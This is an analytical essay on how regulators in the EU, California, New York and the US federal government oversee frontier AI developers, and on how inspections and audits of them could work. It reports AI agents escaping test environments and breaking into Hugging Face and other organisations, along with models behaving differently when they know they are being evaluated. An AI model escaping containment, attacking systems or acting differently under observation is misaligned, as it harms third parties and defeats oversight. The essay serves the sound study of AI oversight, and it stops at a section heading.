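The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that supplies general-purpose AI models in Europe, including American companies. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

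A Code of Practice, drafted for the Commission by independent experts, turns these duties into more specific steps. For example, a company that signs it must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements. Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

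The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. This extension makes little difference at the frontier because developers replace their best models often.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had four main powers (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether the company complies, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, itself or through outside experts, and ask for access to the source code. Article 93 lets it tell the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 lets it impose fines.

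The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million, since 3% of €500 million is €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies if a company withholds a document, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to a model, so a company can be fined as much for obstruction as for the violation it was trying to hide.

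A model evaluation under Article 92 is an inspection, since officials examine the product to see whether the company meets its obligations. But none of these four articles lets officials visit a developer's offices unannounced, as OSHA does at factories and the Commission itself can do when it suspects a cartel. Officials who can test a model but can't look around the company may learn much more about what the model can do than about how staff supervise it.

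### Dialogue before enforcement

The European Commission prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which the AI Office asks a company how it assesses and limits risk and suggests improvements. The Commission held these dialogues throughout the year before it could impose fines and expected to hold more afterwards. It may use its formal powers when dialogue isn't enough.

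This is like combining Washington State's safety consultations and inspections in one meeting, because the company gets advice from an agency that could later fine it. It is a sensible start because the AI Office has to learn from developers how their models and safeguards work, and Bardach and Kagan would expect a company to be more open with an official who isn't looking for a violation.

The disadvantage is that the dialogues are mostly private. If the AI Office persuades one developer to improve its security, the others may never hear about it, so there is little general deterrence. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company fixed a problem or only discussed it.

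The AI Office's unit for this work reportedly has 36 people, about 6% of the number of inspectors OSHA had in September 2025. But that is plausibly enough to get to know perhaps a dozen frontier developers well. It is less clear whether the unit could also run several contested investigations at once, since each would take months of work by people who understand both the models and the law.

The Commission has sources of information besides the developers themselves. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a complaints tool, a channel for companies that build on other companies' models, and a tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool may be especially useful, because often only employees know that a developer ignored a warning during a test.

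### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its formal powers on Monday 24 August 2026, although published accounts give several dates. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in Europe, gives this date. It is consistent with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published that Wednesday, in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that requests had gone out that week.

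The later dates seem to be announcement dates. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) gives 29 August both as the day the Commission sent the requests and as the day Virkkunen confirmed them. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives 1 September, the day Boursorama published *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) with a statement from Virkkunen. Neither can be the date of the first request, because Euractiv had reported that request before both dates.

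Accounts of who received the requests also differ, mainly because some merge two sets of questions. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, and put safety questions only to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen didn't name those developers, but said the Commission had left out some companies because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Huxiu names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients. This is plausible, but none of the three immediately answered when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

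The safety questions covered four subjects:

- how the developer stops people, or an AI, from stealing the model
- how much access it gives outside evaluators
- what it does with safety recommendations from outside
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

These are leading indicators, like a refinery's overdue valve tests. But the answers come from the company, and the Commission would have to test a model or compare documents to check them.

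Mätzler reports that each document was titled "Simple request for information". If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company for ignoring that one, according to Euractiv. This gives a developer some time before it can be fined for refusing.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously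 injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An AI agent could therefore break into another company's servers without the developer having to tell California, as long as nobody was hurt and no other part of the definition applied.

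SB 53 doesn't give anyone the power to conduct routine inspections. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports but can't visit a developer or test its models. Under other state law, California's attorney general can subpoena documents or testimony to investigate a suspected violation. If a company resists, the attorney general has to ask a court to make it comply. The Commission, by contrast, can eventually fine a company for not answering.

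Only the attorney general can sue for a violation of SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An earlier draft of the bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million. The total penalty could depend on what a court counts as one violation. If a developer promised to run a safety test before each release and skipped it for five models, the state could argue that this was five violations, and the developer could argue that it was only one because it made a single decision to skip the tests.

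The duty to follow a framework is easier to enforce against a developer that makes specific promises than against one that makes vague ones. Suppose OSHA had no standard for machine guards and instead asked our metalworking shop to write its own rule and obey it. An owner who promised a guard on every machine could be fined for one unguarded press, while an owner who promised to "consider appropriate protection" would be almost impossible to fine. SB 53 limits this problem by listing subjects that the framework must cover, such as security against theft and the risks of internal use, but it mostly lets the developer decide how much to promise. Publishing the frameworks also helps, because rivals, journalists and employees can see whose promises are weak.

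The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disagreed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). No public enforcement action seems to have followed. The group couldn't sue under SB 53 because only the attorney general can.

### New York's RAISE Act

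New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act is similar to California's SB 53 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to the California law. Large developers will have to publish how they handle severe risks and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days.

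The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The attorney general will bring the cases. Like OSHA, New York sets a higher maximum for repeat violations, but it multiplies the maximum by three and OSHA by ten.

The amended act also sets up an office for frontier AI within New York's Department of Financial Services, which already has experience supervising banks and insurers. Hochul's office announced that the new office would assess large developers and publish annual reports. Its specialists might notice a weak safety framework before anything goes wrong, whereas California's attorney general is more likely to get involved afterwards. Its effect will probably depend on what information its rules let it demand.

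### Federal measures

No general US federal law requires frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

The government has nevertheless kept models off the market. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

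For a developer, losing its two best products for 19 days could easily cost more than SB 53's maximum fine. The government also acted much faster than a regulator that must investigate and then defend a fine in court. But export controls exist to limit what foreigners can obtain, and they impose no general duty to test a model or keep it contained. Deterrence also works better when companies know what to avoid. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Another developer would struggle to tell how to avoid the same treatment.

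A Senate bill would create a more conventional regulator. According to Mills, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. It would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a four-day violation would reach SB 53's maximum penalty, and a year-long one would cost about $91 million. The bill doesn't seem to have come to a vote. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

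| Measure | Main safety duty | Who can look, and how | Maximum sanction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | The Commission, by requesting information and evaluating models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model | In force; Commission assessing replies |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report critical incidents within 15 days or 24 hours | No routine inspection; the attorney general can use subpoenas under other law | $1 million per violation | In force; no known penalty |
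| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Publish safety measures; report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal order of June 2026 | None that is compulsory | The federal government, if the developer agrees | None | Details of the framework not public |
| Federal export controls | No general safety duty | No routine inspection of safety | Withdrawal of the model, in Anthropic's case | Anthropic's two models restored on 1 July |
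| Schatz–Warner bill | Would depend on the final text | A proposed AI Safety Board | $250,000 per violation per day | Not law |

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic has also disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

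Hugging Face seems to have noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, according to California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bonta cites OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. He also alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

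If that is right, a duty to report incidents would not have alerted a regulator during the attack. The deadlines in the EU's code and in SB 53 start only when the developer discovers the incident or its model's part in it. A developer that monitors its models badly therefore has more time to report, and it may never report some incidents. Suppose two developers each lose control of an agent 20 times in a year. If the first notices 16 cases and the second notices 4, a regulator that counted reports would think the second was four times as safe.

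It is unclear how well developers can monitor their own tests. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. If the monitoring AI misses something, inspectors may find no record of it.

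The EU's regulators weren't watching either. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. According to a Euractiv headline, OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. These accounts could both be true if the notice arrived after the blog post. Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. But an information request sent in June would have uncovered the problem only if the AI Office had asked about test environments and OpenAI had known that its own was leaking.

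### Whether the AI Act covers a model still in testing

After the August requests, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests in the autumn, this time about the intrusions. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported these on 9 October. The AI Office sent them because it thought the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Stanciuc adds that the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

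On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc relays this report and the Commission's reply that it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers. The claim that formal investigations are planned therefore rests on a press report based on unnamed sources. Opening them would not mean the Commission had found a violation.

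Its biggest difficulty may be that the intrusions happened during tests. Huxiu points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and that its definition of a provider also depends on putting a model on the market. OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models, so on this reading the safety duties would not yet have applied to them.

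There are decent arguments, though, that EU duties apply before a model's release. A company must notify the European Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty begins before release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers also treat everything a company builds from one large initial training run as a single model, both before and after release. If the experimental models came from the same run as a model that OpenAI already sold in Europe, the Commission could argue that the tests were part of that model's lifecycle. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

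The companies' argument seems stronger for a completely new model that they never meant to release, and the Commission's seems stronger for a model developed from one already on sale. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. The guidelines don't bind the EU's courts, which would make the final decision if a company challenged a fine.

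The answer matters beyond these two cases because developers test their most capable models internally before release, often with fewer safeguards. If the duties start only at release, the Commission could inspect a product closely but have little authority over the tests that led to it. SB 53 covers this period more explicitly, because it requires a developer's framework to address risks from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. But it gives California no power to check how a test is run.

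### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He already had some influence over the company. When he cleared its restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement requiring an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

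He sued on 16 November, just under four months after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. OSHA has six months to issue a citation for a workplace violation as simple as a missing guard, so the suit was not slow by comparison. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), the BBC reported that the suit appeared to be the first by a US state over the incident.

The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's complaint against OpenAI lists two legal grounds, neither of which is SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public when it promised strong safeguards. The second is public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that harms a whole community. He argues that OpenAI put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at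 risk by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards.

SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, since the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a violation of another law as an unlawful business practice. Bonta claims that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, which resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, but an internal policy need not be part of that framework. A ruling for California on the grounds given on the title page wouldn't necessarily mean that OpenAI had violated SB 53.

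There are several possible reasons for relying on the older laws. SB 53 provides for a fine, whereas Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An intrusion without injuries also may not meet SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. Fines under the Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to equal one maximum fine under SB 53, but a court can count a great many violations when a company has misled the public.

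Public nuisance is probably the riskier argument. California's courts accepted it against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and made them pay towards removing it. But Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend the doctrine to a drug company's marketing of opioids. Much of the danger in Bonta's case lies in future tests, whereas the lead paint was already in Californian homes. OpenAI can also argue that lawmakers, who have just written a statute on this subject, should decide how to regulate such tests.

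The most striking allegation is that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of many times OpenAI lost control of its agents. California Attorney General Bonta writes that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that this had happened more than 80 times during testing. No court has examined his account. The complaint's opening summary doesn't define a loss of control, so the count could include anything from an agent that briefly ignored an instruction to another serious intrusion. The count also depends on how hard OpenAI looked, because it could only admit to the cases it had found.

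Bonta also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped the test environment. If he can prove this, it would be much more damaging than the escape itself. OSHA similarly sets higher fines for wilful violations. Huxiu reports that safety experts who looked into the incident concluded that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications as early as May and let training continue. This report supports the allegation but is second-hand.

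Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the subpoenas. According to the complaint, it replied with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Companies often negotiate over a subpoena's scope, and there may have been good reasons for some of the redactions, such as protecting another company's security. But if the complaint's description is accurate, the state was trying to investigate OpenAI using mostly what OpenAI had chosen to publish.

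OpenAI denies hiding its problems. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also said that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Anthropic's disclosures support his first point, but similar failures at competitors don't show that OpenAI took reasonable care. The reports don't settle whether OpenAI answered the subpoenas properly, because a company can publish a great deal and still withhold documents an investigator requests.

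Bonta publicised the case much as OSHA used to publicise large fines. His press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), names OpenAI in the headline and accuses it of "unsafe experiments" in the summary. Other developers will have noticed. OpenAI could object, as employers named by OSHA did, that he had published the accusation before anyone had ruled on it.

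The suit doesn't require OpenAI to change anything until a judge orders it or the two sides settle. But if the case survives early attempts to dismiss it, Bonta's lawyers can demand internal records and question employees under oath, which would be closer to an inspection than anything SB 53 provides.

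## Designing inspections of AI developers

A regulator could inspect every frontier AI developer several times a year, but it would be harder to know which models, teams and records to examine, and to see them as they normally are. Workplace studies support some features of inspections, such as specific standards and surprise checks, but nobody has measured how inspection affects safety at an AI developer. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, largely on terms the companies set themselves.

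### How an AI developer differs from a workplace

Only 12 companies had published a safety framework by May 2025 (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*). OSHA mainly has to decide which of about 8 million workplaces to visit, whereas an AI inspectorate can visit all 12 companies and has to decide what to examine at each one.

The choice of which models to inspect is easy to get wrong. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer runs many models at once, including unfinished versions, research models that only employees use, and versions made for particular customers. An auditor could correctly conclude that the main public product is well controlled but miss a more dangerous model at the same company.

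In the federal OSHA data, sending inspectors where a model predicted the most injuries captured most of the possible gain. The nearest equivalent for AI developers is to start with the AI models that could do the most harm if their safeguards failed, and to add a few others at random. The analogy is loose because Johnson and colleagues could check their predictions against later injuries, but nobody can check a prediction about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

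AI developers have no injury rate to track, and by the rule of three, a few years without a disaster prove little. But inspectors can count lapses in everyday practice. Suppose a developer ran 10,000 tests last quarter and failed to monitor 1% of them. If an inspector picks 300 tests at random, the chance of finding at least one unmonitored test is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If an inspector checks 300 randomly chosen tests and all of them were monitored, the inspector can be fairly confident that the developer monitored at least 99% of its tests. This check doesn't show whether the monitoring would have caught a dangerous model.

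AI models can also cause harm before they are released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in this conclusion because it offers embedded evaluation, but the argument still seems right. An inspectorate that looked only at models ready for release would miss dangers during development, just as a factory inspectorate that examined only finished goods would miss dangerous machinery.

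A developer can change a model's instructions, tools or filters in minutes, so an inspection finding may be out of date within days. A physical safeguard, such as the guard on a machine press, stays in place until someone removes it.

### An inspection from start to finish

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to run hacking tests only in isolated environments and to respond promptly if a model gets out. "Promptly" is too vague to check. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers can turn a framework into a list of controls (specific measures that are either in place or not). Here the controls might be that no test machine can reach the internet, an engineer confirms this every week, and a person looks at each alarm within an hour.

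The Washington State data offer some support for specific standards, because inspections there seemed to outperform advice only for injuries that the rules covered. But the data don't show whether a developer has chosen the right controls. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether the company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework would be good enough if followed. A regulator needs both, because a developer checked only for compliance could pass every inspection by promising very little.

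The inspector then looks at records and systems. For the isolation promise, these would include the written policy, the alarm log and the network settings, but the best check is to sit at a test machine and try to reach the internet. OSHA's records checks in the early 1980s are weak evidence that direct checks work better than reading records. Planned visits, which often went no further than the injury log, did somewhat less good than visits prompted by complaints, but this may be partly because workers who complain lead inspectors to worse hazards.

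Some reviews of AI developers have used documents alone. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work for METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

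METR had far more non-public data for its next review, which covered the risk from using AI to speed up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This conclusion is less comfortable for Anthropic than the earlier review's, though the extra access may not explain the difference because the two reviews covered different subjects. An inspection should at least be able to reach conclusions like this.

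Inspections can also include interviews. OSHA inspectors talk to some workers privately, and Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior management. Others may keep quiet to protect themselves. No workplace study has isolated the effect of interviews. The closest evidence is Heese and Leonelli's finding that workers sent OSHA more complaints after a press release, which suggests that employees know about hazards they haven't yet reported. Interviews probably matter more at an AI developer than in a factory, because an inspector can't see a manager's decision to ignore an alarm the way they can see a missing machine guard.

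There is better evidence for surprise checks. American air was slightly dirtier on days when people knew the monitors were off, and unannounced re-checks helped make auditors in Gujarat more honest. An AI inspector may not need to travel. The regulator could ask for the complete logs of 50 tests picked at random from the previous month, when it would be too late for the developer to go back and run them properly. This would work only if the developer could not edit the logs.

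Unlike in a factory inspection, the model may also detect that an inspection is taking place. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showing that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. Inspectors should therefore compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary internal use, much as Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days.

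If the test machine reaches the internet, the inspector writes a finding, grades its seriousness and sets a deadline for fixing it. The Washington data are decent evidence for inspections that find problems and get them fixed, but weak evidence for any particular wording of the findings, because they can't separate the effect of a citation from the effect of the hazard that prompted it.

Homewood and colleagues give three options for what a developer does before it fixes a problem. It can carry on as normal, delay certain activities until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. For a leaking test environment, the second seems about right, so the developer would run no more hacking tests until the leak was closed. A regulator should also copy the mining rule, under which an operator generally has to fix the hazard even while contesting the citation. Under OSHA's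 rule, a developer that appealed in good faith could keep running the tests until the case ended. The support for the mining rule comes from accident inquiries and common sense, not from an experiment.

The developer may also want time to fix the problem before anyone publishes the finding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include such a delay. That is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, provided the two sides agree on a time limit in advance.

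The last step is a return visit. Gray and Jones and Ko and colleagues suggest that return visits are worthwhile, but their studies can't be used to determine how often to visit an AI developer, where conditions change much faster than in a factory. Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months for the more ambitious approaches. Brundage and colleagues would review slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, add reviews after a major training run, release or incident, and monitor the fastest-changing settings automatically. The second schedule seems better suited to the speed of change, though it depends on monitoring software that somebody also has to check.

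### The proposal for frontier AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed plan so far for checking AI developers. It proposes that private auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims, while governments set standards for the auditors. The plan has four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). The costs below are very rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Cost |
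|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | Partial access to models' inner workings, safety documents, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
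| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models, decisions and staff | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, tamper-evident records, short-notice visits to facilities | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues think that every frontier developer should have at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the leading few should soon move up to AAL-2. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

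Cost is a poor objection to AAL-2. Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. For a developer at that threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue, and for the largest developers the share would be negligible.

The proposal's rules on independence are sensible. Lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the company they audit, and auditors shouldn't depend heavily on one client. People who move between a developer and an auditor should wait before working on audits of their old employer. Auditors' pay can't depend on the result. But the Gujarat trial suggests some harder conditions, and the level proposed for today's leading developers meets few of them.

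| Condition for trusting the report | AAL-2 | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer chooses the auditor | No, though standard contracts would make it harder to shop for a lenient one | Independently selected teams at AAL-4 |
| Someone other than the developer pays | Not necessarily | Yes, from AAL-3 |
| Another body re-checks the auditor's work | Only if governments create the proposed "auditor of auditors" | An oversight body can inspect the audit from AAL-3 |
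| The developer can't prepare for every check | Partly, through some continuous monitoring | Regular unannounced inspections at AAL-4 |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Yet they leave separate payment of auditors until AAL-3, which is odd because collecting fees in a common fund needs no new technology. Gujarat did this with 233 factories.

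Many of Gujarat's old auditors earned too little to take the measurements at all, whereas a $1 million fee should pay for an AI auditor to do real work. But an auditor who writes a harsh report might not be invited back. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping a list of qualified auditors, assigning them by lottery for two or three years at a time, and having a second team repeat part of the work. With only a few organisations qualified, the lottery might sometimes have only two candidates, but that would still be better than letting the developer pick.

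Several people who worked on the proposal belong to METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, a non-profit that studies model behaviour. These organisations would get more work if governments adopted the proposal, so its recommendation of private auditors over public ones deserves a little extra scrutiny, though its arguments may still be right.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A periodic audit could still miss what happens between visits. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by October six people from METR were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise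 in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

An evaluator on site can see things that no final test would reveal. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who watch models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and uses them, and speak directly to staff. If OpenAI's employees did notice unusual communications in May, as Huxiu reported, an on-site evaluator with access to the logs might have asked about them two months before the intrusion became public, but might also have accepted the same explanation that everyone else did.

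OpenAI's pilots are much narrower than a resident inspector's job. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one. Transluce gets six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report, and Transluce can say publicly if the removals affected its conclusions.

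One term bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a particular problem because the Hugging Face intrusion began in internal experiments. The unredacted findings still go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will read them. A public inspector could receive the same findings and keep the sensitive parts secret, while still having the power to act on them.

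Apollo Research has more time, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a further rule that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that it refused.

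OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz fairly concludes that the company voluntarily chose credible partners but that the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

All of these evaluators have a basic weakness, which is that they need the developer's permission to do their work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. A nuclear plant, by contrast, can't expel the NRC's resident inspectors. Regulators could give AI inspectors the same legal right of access and otherwise keep much of what the pilots are now working out, such as secure equipment and rules on redaction.

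Gyges also thinks that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. This is the capture problem that the NRC tries to limit with its seven-year rule, and it could be worse in AI, where experts tend to know each other before any of them becomes an inspector. METR's conclusion about Anthropic's warning threshold is some evidence of independence, but it is one case, and METR still agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low.

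Rotating inspectors would help, but the NRC's resident inspectors often moved on after a year or two, and inexperience may have been the bigger problem. It might be better to pair a long-serving inspector with one who is replaced every year, and occasionally have a team from a different developer repeat their work.

### Secrets on both sides

Letting more people see a developer's secrets makes a leak more likely. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without the developer's safeguards. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that came through third parties of all kinds. We can't use that count to estimate the risk of each inspection without knowing how many third parties had access.

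Inspectors rarely need to take anything away with them. An inspector checking whether test machines are isolated, for example, doesn't need a copy of the model weights. Developers can have inspectors work on monitored company devices, log the files they open, and split the most sensitive material among several people. These precautions slow inspections and give developers a respectable excuse to refuse access, so a regulator needs somebody to settle such disputes quickly. Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, an auditor who met an unjustified refusal would assume the worst about what the company was withholding.

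Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* that evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. If a developer sees the questions, it can train its model to answer them, and the model will then look safer than it is. This is much like telling a factory the date of its inspection, except that the damage lasts until the evaluators write a new test.

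### Finding people who can do the work

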